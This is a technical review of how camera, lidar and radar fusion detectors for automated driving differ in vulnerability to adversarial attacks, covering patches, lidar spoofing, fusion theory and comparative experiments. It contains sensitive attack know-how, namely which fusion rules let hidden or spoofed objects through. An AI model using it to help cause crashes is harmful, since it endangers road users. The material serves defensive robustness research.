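# How Early, Deep and Late Sensor Fusion Differ in Adversarial Vulnerability

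## Where sensor data are combined and how detectors are attacked

Sensor fusion in automated driving means combining the measurements of several sensors into one description of the vehicle's surroundings. Much of the research pairs cameras with lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light, and some pairs cameras with radar. A neural network usually detects the objects, and small deliberate changes to its input, called adversarial attacks, can make it fail. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) note in *Fusion Is Not Enough* that people in the field generally regard fusion as a defense, since an attacker who has corrupted the camera image still has to deal with the lidar. How much protection fusion gives may depend on whether the data are combined in the raw input, in a network's internal features, or only after each sensor's own detector has produced its list of objects.

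### What the sensors measure and what a detector returns

A camera records color and texture at high resolution, but it captures an object's direction and not its distance, so a small car nearby and a larger one further off can fill the same pixels. Lidar measures distance by sending out infrared light and timing its return, which gives the three-dimensional position of each point that reflects a pulse (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*). The resulting point cloud is sparse. With a typical 32-beam scanner, only about 5% of the features in the camera image have a matching lidar point (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022, *BEVFusion*). Each lidar point also carries little information about the object it lies on. *PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) shows a pedestrian and a pole 25 meters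 from the vehicle that look nearly the same in the point cloud but plainly different in the image.

*Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) rates radar excellent at measuring range and velocity and at coping with darkness and bad weather, but poor on angular resolution and semantic information, meaning what kind of thing an object is. Radar also produces few returns, and some of them are clutter, or spurious measurements. The paper rates cameras excellent on semantic information and angular resolution, but poor at measuring velocity and at coping with darkness and bad weather.

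An object detector turns these measurements into a list of objects. *Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines the output for each object as a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a 3D box with a center, a size and a heading. The box encloses the whole object, even if part of it is hidden. Later detectors add to this output. *TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022), for example, also predicts the object's velocity and a probability for each class. That probability also serves as a confidence score, and driving software generally discards boxes with low scores. An attacker can therefore make a car vanish from the list by pushing its score below the cut-off, without erasing the car from the data.

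Most current fusion detectors have the same parts, which Cheng and colleagues describe as backbones, a fusion step and a detection head. A backbone is a network that converts one sensor's raw data into features, which are arrays of learned numbers that summarize what lies at each location. The head converts features into boxes. Designs differ in where the fusion step sits and what passes through it.

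### One car, five designs

Suppose a car is 30 meters ahead. It fills a small rectangle in the front camera's image, and a few dozen lidar points lie on its rear.

Point decoration adds image information to the lidar points before the main detector runs. In PointPainting, an image network first gives every pixel a score for each class. The software then uses the known positions of the two sensors to project each lidar point into the image, and appends the scores of the pixel where it lands to that point. On KITTI, a benchmark of driving recordings with camera images and lidar, a point starts as four numbers (three coordinates and a reflectance value) and gains four more, for car, pedestrian, cyclist and background. The points on the example car reach the lidar detector with a high car score attached. The detector still receives every point, including those that the image network scored wrongly,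 so it can in principle recognize the car from its shape.

*PointAugmenting* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) replaces the class scores with 64 learned image features per point, taken from a 2D object detector. It also keeps the lidar and camera data separate for longer. After an initial encoding, the two sets of features run through separate branches, and the network then concatenates them (joins them end to end) on an overhead map. The design is therefore something of a hybrid between point decoration and feature-level fusion. As in PointPainting, image information enters only where there is a lidar point.

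Cascaded fusion uses one sensor to select the data that the next stage examines. In Frustum PointNets, a 2D detector draws a rectangle around the car in the camera image. The software extends this rectangle into a frustum, a region of space that widens with distance from the camera, and collects the lidar points inside it. One network separates the points on the car from those on the road or a building behind it, and further networks locate the car's true center and fit a 3D box around it. The design assumes exactly one object of interest per frustum. It also depends heavily on the rectangle, because if the image detector misses the car, no later stage searches the lidar points for it. Vora and colleagues object to this on grounds of ordinary accuracy, since the whole system can find only the objects that the first stage detects.

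Feature-level fusion gives each sensor its own feature extractor and lets one shared network turn the combined features into detections. Attention is one way to combine them. An attention layer takes a query vector *q*, which stands for a candidate object or a location, compares it with key vectors *k* from the other data, and returns a weighted sum of the associated value vectors *v*:

$$\sum_{k,v} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qk}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v$$

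Here *d* is the number of entries in each vector, and the softmax function makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. Features that match the query better get larger weights.

TransFusion first uses overhead lidar features to make a heat map of probable object centers. The strongest candidates become object queries, and a first layer predicts an initial box from each query. A second layer adds image features to the example car's query, giving less weight to features farther from where the box's center falls in the image. The network then predicts the final box and its scores. Small or distant objects may return too few lidar points to produce a query, so Bai and colleagues add a module that uses image features to help choose the initial candidates.

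Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepInteraction*, argue that merging two sensors into a single representation discards much of the information particular to each. Their network keeps separate camera and lidar representations throughout. The two exchange information by attention in both directions, and five decoder layers then refine each box, alternating between image features and lidar features. The sensors are still not independent, because both influence the single final box and its score.

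Bird's-eye-view (BEV) fusion places both sensors' features on a common overhead grid. For lidar, the software only has to flatten the height dimension. Camera features have no distance, so the network of Liu and colleagues estimates the probability of each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 meters for every camera feature, then spreads the feature along its line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. Six cameras yield about two million such points per frame. The network pools them into grid cells, concatenates the camera and lidar features cell by cell, and passes the result through convolutional layers to the head. If the depth prediction is good, the image features of the example car land mostly in cells about 30 meters ahead; otherwise they land in front of the car or behind it, and the convolutional layers have to compensate for the misalignment.

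A second design from the same year is also called *BEVFusion*. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) wanted a camera stream that keeps working when the lidar fails. Earlier designs could not offer this because they used lidar points or lidar-based proposals to fetch image features. In this design, the camera and lidar streams each produce an overhead feature map independently. A fusion module concatenates the maps, mixes them with a learned filter, and multiplies each feature channel by a weight between 0 and 1, which it computes from the channel averages over the whole map. This weighting can reduce a channel across the entire scene but not in just one part of it. A single head then converts the fused map into boxes.

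Decision-level fusion combines the data last. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) describes it as two independent perception models that each produce 3D boxes, followed by a post-processing step that merges the boxes. The standard example is the classic pipeline of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Hallyburton and colleagues describe decision-level fusion as processing each sensor's data separately and merging the results later, for instance in tracking, which follows objects from frame to frame.

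The example car now appears twice, perhaps as a lidar box at 30 meters and a camera box at 32. The merging step has to match the two boxes to one car and assign it a single position and score. If only one detector reports the car, a rule must determine whether that is enough, and Cheng and colleagues stress that the outcome then depends on the relative weights of the sensors. In Apollo, they write, lidar had the higher weight. The separation also complicates engineering, because merging rules are usually not differentiable, so they supply no gradient for training the whole chain jointly, and developers have to maintain three modules instead of one.

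### The same words for different designs

None of these names is standard, and the same network can be called early in one paper and late in another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, compare "early" and "late" fusion in two versions of YOLOv4, an image detector. Their early version adds two lidar channels to the red, green and blue of the image: a depth map, and a map of how far each filled-in depth value lies from a real lidar point. Their late version extracts features from the image and from the lidar maps separately, concatenates them and feeds them to a shared box head. It has no separate camera or lidar detector that could report a car by itself. Cheng and colleagues count both data-level and feature-level fusion as "early", so this late version would be early in their scheme.

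Papers also disagree about how to classify PointAugmenting. Wang, Ma and colleagues say it uses "late fusion" because it has two branches, while *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* lists it as early. *DeepFusion* (2022), which presents its own feature-level design, also puts PointAugmenting at the input level and reserves "mid-level" for networks that combine features after extraction. Cheng and colleagues cite PointPainting under both data-level and feature-level fusion. The table also includes AVOD, an older detector that pools features from both sensors inside shared 3D proposals.

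| Design | Name used from here on | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| PointPainting | Point decoration, a form of input-level (early) fusion | Vora and colleagues: "sequential"; Bai and colleagues: "point-level" |
| PointAugmenting | Point decoration, with a later feature-level stage | Wang, Ma and colleagues: "late"; *DeepFusion*: "input level" |
| Five-channel YOLOv4 | Input-level (early) fusion | Wang, Wu and colleagues: "early" |
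| Frustum PointNets | Cascaded fusion | Hallyburton and colleagues: "cascaded semantic"; Bai and colleagues: "result-level"; Liu and colleagues: "proposal-level"; Vora and colleagues: "detection seeding" |
| AVOD | Feature-level (deep) fusion | Hallyburton and colleagues: "feature-level"; Bai and colleagues: "proposal-level"; Vora and colleagues: "object-centric" |
| TransFusion | Feature-level (deep) fusion | Liang and colleagues: "feature-level"; Liu and colleagues: "proposal-level" |
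| Both BEVFusion designs | BEV fusion, a form of feature-level fusion | Cheng and colleagues: "feature-level", within "early" |
| Two-branch YOLOv4 with a shared head | Late feature fusion | Wang, Wu and colleagues: "late" |
| Separate detectors, as in Baidu Apollo | Decision-level (late) fusion | Hallyburton and colleagues: "integrated semantic"; Cheng and colleagues: "decision-level" |

From here on, "late fusion" without further qualification refers only to the last row, in which each sensor has its own complete, separately run detector and the merging step handles only the resulting objects. The row above it is the easiest to confuse with it, because its features are combined near the end of the network, but still inside one network. Bai and colleagues use "result-level" for the cascade, where the image detector's result determines which lidar points are used, although the term sounds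 like a synonym for decision-level.

### What an attacker wants, changes and knows

Hallyburton and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. A false negative is a real object missing from the output, and the vehicle may drive into it. A false positive is an object that does not exist, which may set off emergency braking or a dangerous lane change. They add translation, in which the detector reports a real object in the wrong place. They needed this category because some cascades allow only one 3D box per 2D box, so a false box that takes the slot replaces the true one. Reporting a car as closer than it is may cause hard braking, and reporting it as further away or in another lane may cause a collision.

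The simplest route to any of these outcomes, at least on paper, is a pixel perturbation, a small change to many image values. Wang, Wu and colleagues state the attacker's problem in a form that covers the lidar as well. For two sensors it reads:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\delta_2} L\big(f(x_1+\delta_1 m_1,\; x_2+\delta_2 m_2;\; \theta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon_i$$

The detector *f* has parameters θ and receives the image *x*₁ and the lidar data *x*₂; *L* measures how far its output is from the correct answer *y*. The attacker picks the changes δ. A mask *m* confines each change to a region, and ε caps its size. In an attack on one sensor, the other sensor's δ is zero. Wang, Wu and colleagues cap each value separately, so each pixel can shift by a few brightness steps and each lidar point by a few tenths of a meter. One of their two masks allows changes anywhere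 in the input, and the other allows them only inside the cars' bounding boxes. Changing every pixel requires access to the data inside the vehicle, and the second mask is meant to better reflect what an outside attacker could do.

An adversarial patch, one way to attack a detector from outside, is a printed pattern with no limit on its contrast, fixed to an object or to the scene. Cheng and colleagues optimize some patches for the road surface and others for the target itself. A flat print has almost no shape, so it affects the camera and leaves the lidar's geometry largely unchanged. It is also cheap, whereas attacks that involve the lidar have required photodiodes and laser diodes or industrial 3D printers. A physical object with optimized shape and texture takes more effort to make, but it can affect both sensors at once because its surface changes the pixels and its shape changes the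 lidar points.

Lidar spoofing uses laser pulses to make the scanner record points where no object stands. Hallyburton and colleagues assume an attacker who can add up to 200 points but cannot tamper with the camera. Radar corruption alters radar measurements, either through a false signal from outside the vehicle or through changes to the data inside it. Ordinary radar data contain clutter, so a false return is not suspicious merely because no other sensor confirms it.

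Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have its parameters and can compute how each input value affects the output, which is how researchers usually solve the problem above. In a black-box attack, they don't have the parameters. Hallyburton and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who knows neither the model nor its architecture, but who needs the approximate position of a real object in the scene for some attacks. Between these two cases, an attacker optimizes an attack on a similar model and hopes it also works on the target.

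In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes against the complete system, including the fusion rule. White-box knowledge of one component does not make an attack adaptive. For example, a patch optimized only against Apollo's camera detector does not account for the lidar detector or the step that merges the two detectors' outputs. For a feature-level network there is little difference between the two kinds of attack, because gradients run from the final boxes back to the image through the whole network. In late fusion, a merging rule without gradients interrupts that path, and a test can easily end up attacking only one component. The failure of such an attack is weaker evidence of the system's resistance than the failure of an adaptive one.

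### How to measure the damage

Most studies of published detectors report mean average precision, or mAP. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the score cut-off raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number for each class, and mAP is the mean over classes. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers print it as a percentage.

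Papers differ in what they count as a match. On nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes with six cameras and lidar, Yang and colleagues explain that the score averages over four distance thresholds (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters) and ten classes. If a detector places the example car 3 meters from its true position, the box is correct at the 4-meter threshold and wrong at the other three. Wang, Wu and colleagues use 2D boxes in the image, so their mAP values are not comparable with nuScenes scores.

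Without any attack, the BEVFusion of Liang and colleagues, using a lidar network from TransFusion, scores 0.227 on the nuScenes validation set from the camera alone, 0.649 from lidar alone and 0.679 from both. The camera therefore adds 0.03 to the lidar score, and an attack that only cancelled its contribution should lower the combined score by about that much. A far larger drop would mean that corrupted image features had impaired the network's use of intact lidar data.

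The other common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. It captures failures that mAP tends to hide. One missed pedestrian directly ahead barely changes an average over thousands of objects, but it makes an attempt to hide that pedestrian a complete success. The weakness of the success rate is that studies set different goals. One may require a false car within a few meters of a chosen spot, while another may accept any missed detection. Cheng and colleagues also report how far the target's confidence score falls. If a car's score drops by half but stays above the cut-off, this measure records the drop, while a success rate that requires the car to disappear counts the attempt as a failure.

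## What theory predicts for each design

An attack on the camera can change the final list of objects only through the calculations that link camera data to that list. In a feature-level network, those calculations combine camera and lidar data many times before predicting any boxes. Late fusion combines the sensors' results once, in a merging step that receives only boxes and scores. Simple models of both designs give definite predictions, but a real detector may violate their assumptions.

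### How one changed feature spreads

Cheng and colleagues work through a very small feature-level network. The image backbone produces two features, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the lidar backbone produces three, *b*₁ to *b*₃. The fusion step concatenates them, and the next layer computes three fused features, each a weighted sum of all five:

$$c_i = w_{i,1}a_1 + w_{i,2}a_2 + w_{i,3}b_1 + w_{i,4}b_2 + w_{i,5}b_3 \qquad (i = 1, 2, 3)$$

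Suppose a patch changes *a*₁ by an amount Δ and leaves the other four features alone. Substituting *a*₁ + Δ gives

$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i,1}\Delta$$

All three fused features change even though the lidar data are intact, unless one of the weights is zero. Later layers work only with the fused features, so they receive no clean copy of the lidar measurement. How much each feature changes depends on the weights, which training normally selects for accuracy on clean data. Cheng and colleagues note that this attack would have no effect if the network passed on only *a*₂.

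A small camera weight protects less than one might expect, because the damage depends on the product of weight and change. Say an image feature normally has a value near 1 and a weight of 0.1, while a lidar feature of similar size has a weight of 1. The camera then contributes 0.1 to the sum. If a patch drives the image feature to 50, the contribution becomes 5 and swamps the lidar. The gradient that an attacker follows when optimizing a patch has the same structure. For a pixel *x* and an attack loss *L*, it is

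$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_{j}\left(\sum_{k}\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k}\,w_{k,j}\right)\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}$$

The first factor measures how strongly the rest of the network reacts to the fused features, *w* is the fusion weight, and the last factor measures how strongly the image backbone reacts to the pixel. A large value in one can make up for a small value in another. The derivation therefore shows that a camera attack on a fusion network is possible, but its severity has to be measured experimentally.

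Many published detectors compute their fusion weights from the data, so an attack may change the weights as well as the features. In an attention layer the weights sum to one, which limits the share any one feature can receive. But the keys that determine those shares are computed partly from the image features, so corrupted image features may raise their own weight. The channel weighting in Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion has a similar weakness, because corrupted features shift the averages from which the network computes the weights. A network could learn to give corrupted features less weight, but it is unlikely to if its training data never contained any.

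### How training divides shared information

Two sensors that measure partly the same thing leave the network a choice, because it can take the common information from either one. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analyzed this choice in a linear model. The quantity to predict, *y*, has three components:

$$y = \beta_1^T z_1 + \beta_2^T z_2 + \beta_3^T z_3$$

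Only the first sensor measures *z*₁, only the second measures *z*₂, and both measure *z*₃. For a camera and a lidar, *z*₁ can represent color, *z*₂ depth, and *z*₃ whatever marks something as an object. The fusion model weights the first sensor's measurement of *z*₃ by *g*₁ and the second's by *g*₂. Its predictions on clean data are perfect whenever *g*₁ + *g*₂ = β₃, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one split of the weights over another.

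Corruption of one sensor brings out the difference. If every input of sensor *i* receives uncorrelated random noise with variance σ², the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\lVert\beta_i\rVert^2 + \lVert g_i\rVert^2\right)$$

Kim and Ghosh look for the split that minimizes the larger of the two errors. If one sensor's private information outweighs everything the other sensor supplies (‖β₂‖² ≥ ‖β₁‖² + ‖β₃‖², for example), the best model takes all the shared information from the other sensor. Otherwise the best split makes the two errors equal:

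$$g_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2 - \lVert\beta_1\rVert^2}{\lVert\beta_3\rVert^2}\right)\beta_3, \qquad g_2 = \beta_3 - g_1$$

An appendix extends the analysis to adversarial attacks on a logistic classifier, a linear model that outputs a class. An attacker who can shift every input of one sensor by up to ε can lower the classifier's margin (its distance from a wrong answer) by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights on that sensor. The table applies both formulas to single numbers, with β₁ = 1, β₂ = 4 and β₃ = 5.

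| Weight on the shared information (sensor 1 / sensor 2) | Squared error, noise in sensor 1 / sensor 2 (units of σ²) | Lost margin, attack on sensor 1 / sensor 2 (units of ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 5 | 1 / 41 | 1 / 9 |
| 2.5 / 2.5 | 7.25 / 22.25 | 3.5 / 6.5 |
| 4 / 1 | 17 / 17 | 5 / 5 |

All three models are equally accurate on clean data. The first is nearly immune to faults in sensor 1 but very vulnerable to faults in sensor 2. Ordinary robust training, which adds noise to both sensors at once, leads to the even split in the middle row, whose worst-case error is still above the optimum. Noise in sensor 2 adds at least 16σ² to the error under any split, because no other sensor measures *z*₂.

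For adversarial attacks on this classifier, Kim and Ghosh conclude that training against attacks on both sensors at once can do as well as training against one at a time, provided the sensors' private contributions are reasonably balanced. But it may not always do as well. The two margin losses add up to 10 in every row of the table, so training against simultaneous attacks does not favor the last row over the first.

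The theorem covers linear models, and its main form covers random noise. Kim and Ghosh's experiments with a deep network also used only random corruption. They averaged the camera and lidar features in AVOD, the older feature-level detector. Average precision for 3D detection of easy cars was 76.4 out of 100 on clean data and 47.4 with strong Gaussian noise in whichever sensor lowered the score more. Training with noise in one sensor at a time raised the noisy score to 71.7. A different fusion layer, which learns which camera and lidar channels to mix, reached 62.0 without special training.

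These gains may not hold against an attacker. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022), Yang, Lin and colleagues adapted the same kind of layer to a 2D detector with three inputs and trained the detector on adversarial changes to one input at a time. Its average precision for cars was 71.4 on clean data and 4.0 under an attack on the image.

### Earlier mixing, decorated points and cascades

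The contamination formula also applies to input-level fusion, with pixel values and lidar depths in place of the features. Each first-layer filter of the five-channel YOLOv4 computes a weighted sum of color and depth values. After that layer, no feature depends on lidar alone unless training has set some filters' color weights close to zero.

This does not necessarily make input-level fusion the weaker design. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, a first-layer sum can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute color weights. A separate image backbone can amplify the same small pixel change through dozens of layers before fusion. But separate backbones also let a defender check the features of each input against the others. The defense of Yang, Lin and colleagues does this, and it assumes a network that extracts those features separately.

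Point decoration limits what a camera attack can change in the detector's input. In PointPainting, the attack can alter only the four class scores attached to each lidar point, not the point's coordinates or reflectance. The scores also have a fixed range, so an attacker can make a car's points score confidently as background but cannot make a score arbitrarily large. PointAugmenting's 64 learned features are not necessarily bounded in this way. Both designs use the image only at lidar points, so a camera attack alone cannot create an object in an empty stretch of road, but it can mislabel real points on a wall or a bush. Decoration may also help a lidar attacker, because a false point on the camera's line of sight to a real car receives that car's class scores.

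Some input-level designs turn image pixels into virtual 3D points and add them to the lidar cloud. This removes the restriction, because a camera attack then changes the geometry itself. Cheng and colleagues regard the virtual points as the most vulnerable part of such models, because manipulated points easily mislead lidar detectors.

In a cascade, the lidar stage cannot correct a miss by the image detector, so the chance of detecting the car is the chance that the image stage finds it multiplied by the chance that the lidar stage then succeeds. If an attack cuts the first probability to 0.10 and the second is 0.95, the chance of detection is 0.095. Perfect lidar data could raise it only to 0.10.

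A false image box creates a frustum where there should be none. Frustum PointNets is designed to find one object in every frustum, so its later stages select the most plausible candidate and have no clear way to report that no object is there. How often the cascade then reports a false car depends on what the lidar recorded in that direction.

### Merging finished detections

Late fusion uses an explicit rule instead of learned weights, so its behavior is easier to calculate. Suppose the camera and lidar detectors each find a real car with probability 0.95, and their errors are independent. An attack then cuts the camera detector's probability to 0.10.

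A rule that accepts a car if either detector reports it fails only when both miss, so it detects the car with probability 1 − 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.955. A rule that requires both reports detects it with probability 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. Without an attack, these probabilities would be 0.998 and 0.903, so the attack reduces detection by about 4% under the first rule and 89% under the second.

If the attacker instead creates a false car, the camera detector reports it with probability 0.90, and the lidar detector makes the same mistake by chance with probability 0.01. Accepting either report, the rule that protected the real car, lets the false car through with probability 1 − 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.901. Requiring both reports reduces that probability to 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009.

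Engineers call these the OR rule and the AND rule. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) treats both as cases of the *k*-out-of-*n* rule, which accepts an object when at least *k* of *n* detectors report it. The merged output can also follow one sensor alone. The table gives the probability that a car appears in the merged output, assuming that an attack on the lidar is as effective as the one on the camera. High values are good in the two columns for a real car and bad in the two for a false car.

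| Rule | Real car, camera attacked | Real car, lidar attacked | False car in camera | False car in lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Both detectors | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Lidar alone decides | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Two of three, with radar | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A system that follows the lidar resists both camera attacks but has no defense against lidar attacks. Any fixed rule for two sensors has a similar weakness if the attacker can choose which sensor to corrupt. For example, the lidar detector may report a car when the camera detector does not. Either the car is real and someone has hidden it from the camera, or the road is empty and someone has spoofed the lidar. The merging step receives the same two reports in both situations, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of them. Extra evidence, such as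 earlier frames or signs of tampering, may distinguish the two. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a system that detects the disagreement can raise an alarm but still cannot tell which sensor to trust.

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, derived a general limit of this kind for networks of identical sensors that send yes-or-no reports to a central unit. The unit knows what fraction of the sensors an attacker controls, but not which ones. Once that fraction reaches one half and the captured sensors invert every report, the unit can do no better than guess from the prior odds. A system with two sensors reaches this limit when the attacker controls one of them. If each sensor is right 95% of the time, an object that is present produces a "yes" with probability ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.05 = ½. A printed patch gives an attacker less control than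 this model assumes, so the result describes the worst case.

The last row of the table adds a radar detector with the same error rates. If the camera misses a real car, lidar and radar can still form a majority, and a false object from the camera usually gets no second vote. This protection ends when the attacker reaches two sensors. With two detection probabilities cut to 0.10, the vote finds a real car only 18% of the time. Voting also requires a third detector nearly as good as the others, which is hard to achieve with radar. If radar found only 60% of real cars, the detection probability of 0.912 in the table would fall to 0.61.

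### Weighted scores

Many systems merge confidence scores instead of yes-or-no reports. For example, a system might give the camera a weight of 0.3 and the lidar a weight of 0.7, with a cut-off of 0.5. If a car scores 0.9 in both detectors and an attack drives the camera score to zero, the fused score is still 0.63, so the system detects the car. A false object that scores 1 in the camera and 0 in the lidar reaches only 0.3, so the system rejects it. For clear objects, this weighted rule behaves like following the lidar alone and has the same weakness to lidar attacks.

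A camera attack can hide an object that the lidar detects with only marginal confidence. For example, a distant car with a lidar score of 0.6 has a fused score of 0.69 when the camera also detects it and 0.42 when it doesn't, so the attack causes the system to miss the car. Cheng and colleagues attribute the success of earlier lidar-only attacks on Apollo to the higher weight Apollo gives lidar results, so the same attacks might fail on a system that gives lidar less weight.

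The same ingredients give a guarantee for classifiers that average the scores of separate models. Let *m*ᵢ be model *i*'s confidence margin, here the gap between its score for the correct class and its score for the closest rival. Let *w*ᵢ be its weight and τᵢ its Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. An attack δ on sensor 1 cannot overturn a correct answer as long as

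$$\lVert\delta\rVert < \frac{w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2}{w_1 \tau_1}$$

*Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the robustness of late fusion from these three quantities and concludes that larger margins in the individual models make the combination more robust. The bound also improves when the attacked sensor has a low weight. However, τ₁ can be very large for a deep network, which makes the guaranteed range tiny. *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization* (2022) addresses τ₁ with a fusion method that limits how far the combined prediction moves when one input changes.

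### What separate detectors still share

The usual argument for late fusion is that separate detectors have no common path for an attacker to exploit. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes this argument about accidental failures. A single channel that combines camera, radar and lidar has redundancy but no independence, whereas two independent channels that each fail with probability *p* fail together with probability *p*².

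*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) bases its safety case for a two-of-three vote on an assumption looser than independence, that two subsystems fail together at most *c* times as often as independent ones would. The probability of a dangerous miss is then at most 3*cp*², and the probability of either a dangerous miss or a false alarm is at most 6*cp*². Engineers could validate such a system with on the order of 10⁵ test examples per subsystem instead of 10⁹ for the whole system. The paper supports the assumption by arguing that bad weather impairs cameras but largely spares radar, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but not cameras.

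Measurements on simpler networks are less encouraging. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers with separate data, architectures and starting weights. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation near 0.60. For two detectors that each miss 5% of cars, that correlation would raise the joint miss rate from 0.25% to 3.1%, so *c* would be about 12. The bound on misses in the two-of-three vote would then be 9.3%, which is worse than a single detector's 5%. When the researchers gave the networks different views of a 3D digit, as a simple substitute for different sensors, the correlation fell but not to zero. Classifying digits and small photographs is very different from detecting cars with camera and lidar, so the 0.60 figure should not be applied to those detectors.

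Correlated errors matter less for the attack calculation than for these safety cases. If the lidar detector still finds 95% of cars during a camera attack, the either-detector rule finds at least 95%, however the errors overlap. A rule that requires both detectors to agree can never find more than the camera's 10%. Late fusion needs the camera attack to leave the lidar detector's performance unchanged. The attack still removes the benefit of squaring the failure rate, because once the camera fails almost every time, the chance that both fail is close to *p*, the lidar's own failure rate in the scene the attacker has picked.

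Separate training does not provide this protection if the merging step combines raw network outputs. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained one network for each of three inputs from KITTI: the color image, a lidar depth map and a depth map computed from stereo images. They then averaged the networks' outputs just before the step that produces boxes. An attack on the color image that could shift each pixel by up to 16 of 256 brightness steps cut average precision for cars from 93.6 to 12.6. Attacks on either depth map cut it to about 3. The image attack had a similar effect on a network that concatenated the features internally, cutting its score from 93.5 to 14.3. A network trained on the two depth maps alone scored 90.4, so the inputs that the image attack left clean still contained enough information to detect cars well.

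A likely reason is that raw outputs are unbounded. If two networks give a car +3 and the attacked one gives it −20, the average is about −4.7 and the car goes undetected. If the same outputs are first converted to probabilities, they become roughly 0.95, 0.95 and 0, and their average of 0.63 is high enough to detect the car. True late fusion merges finished boxes with bounded scores, so the experiment doesn't refute it. The experiment shows that training the networks separately is not enough, and that the form in which their outputs are combined matters a good deal.

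Late fusion may also discard information that helps identify which sensor has been attacked. As a defense, Yang, Lin and colleagues trained an extra network to spot the input that disagrees with the other two and exclude it. Average precision under the image attack rose to 85.1, even though the attack took the defense into account. The network identified an attacked image 93.5% of the time from internal features and 86.8% of the time from box coordinates and confidences, which are the only information late fusion passes on.

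Even in true late fusion, a single cause can affect several inputs before they reach the detectors. In the experiment above, a patch in the scene would affect both the color image and the stereo depth map, because both come from cameras, and a majority vote over the experiment's three inputs could then produce the result the attacker wants. An object with an adversarial shape and texture affects both camera and lidar. Strong light can also affect both. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that it overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and that safety violations became significantly more frequent.

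Both detectors also share calibration and timing. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list miscalibration, software errors and mismatched clocks among the causes of sensor faults. If the stored position of one sensor is wrong, two detectors that work correctly can report the same car at positions several meters apart. The merging step may then drop the car if it requires both reports, or list it twice if it accepts either. It can fail in the same way when an attack shifts one detector's box without hiding the car from either sensor.

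## Experiments that change only the point of fusion

The most direct way to measure the effect of the fusion point is to build versions of the same detector that differ only in the depth at which they combine the sensors, then attack each one in the same way. Few researchers have done this with camera and lidar. Wang, Wu and colleagues did it twice. In June 2020 they concluded that late feature fusion resisted attacks better, but in the version they published in January 2022 they concluded that input-level fusion did.

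### The 2020 result

The 2020 experiments used 66 test cases from KITTI, each with a car directly in front of the vehicle. The attacker put a sticker with an optimized pattern on that car. Against YOLOv3, the attack succeeded in about 92% of cases with input-level fusion and about 75% with late feature fusion, a difference of roughly 11 cases.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried the sticker on two image classifiers, which label a scene without locating anything in it. The sticker succeeded against VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, in 64% of cases with input-level fusion and 45% with late feature fusion. Against ResNet, which has connections that skip layers, the figures were 39% and 22%.

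The gap between the fusion designs is therefore 17 to 19 percentage points in all three networks, which is surprisingly consistent for so small a test. The choice of network mattered more. Replacing VGG with ResNet lowered the attack success rate by 25 points for input-level fusion and 23 points for late feature fusion, and attacks succeeded less often against the ResNet with input-level fusion than against the VGG with late feature fusion. The lidar attacks in this version were weak, so the result applies mainly to camera attacks.

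### The 2022 result

For the published version, the team rebuilt the experiment around YOLOv4 and compared the five-channel input-level network with the two-branch network that has a shared head. They also included one network that uses only the camera and one that uses only the lidar maps. The task is 2D detection so that all four networks can share one basic design.

The main tests used the Waymo dataset of driving recordings. The researchers trained on a tenth of its front-camera frames and tested on 202 images, one from each sequence in the validation set. They also ran the experiment on 118 KITTI images. Without an attack, the mAP scores were as follows.

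| Network | Waymo | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Input-level fusion | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| Late feature fusion | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Camera only | 0.322 | 0.441 |
| Lidar only | 0.238 | 0.323 |

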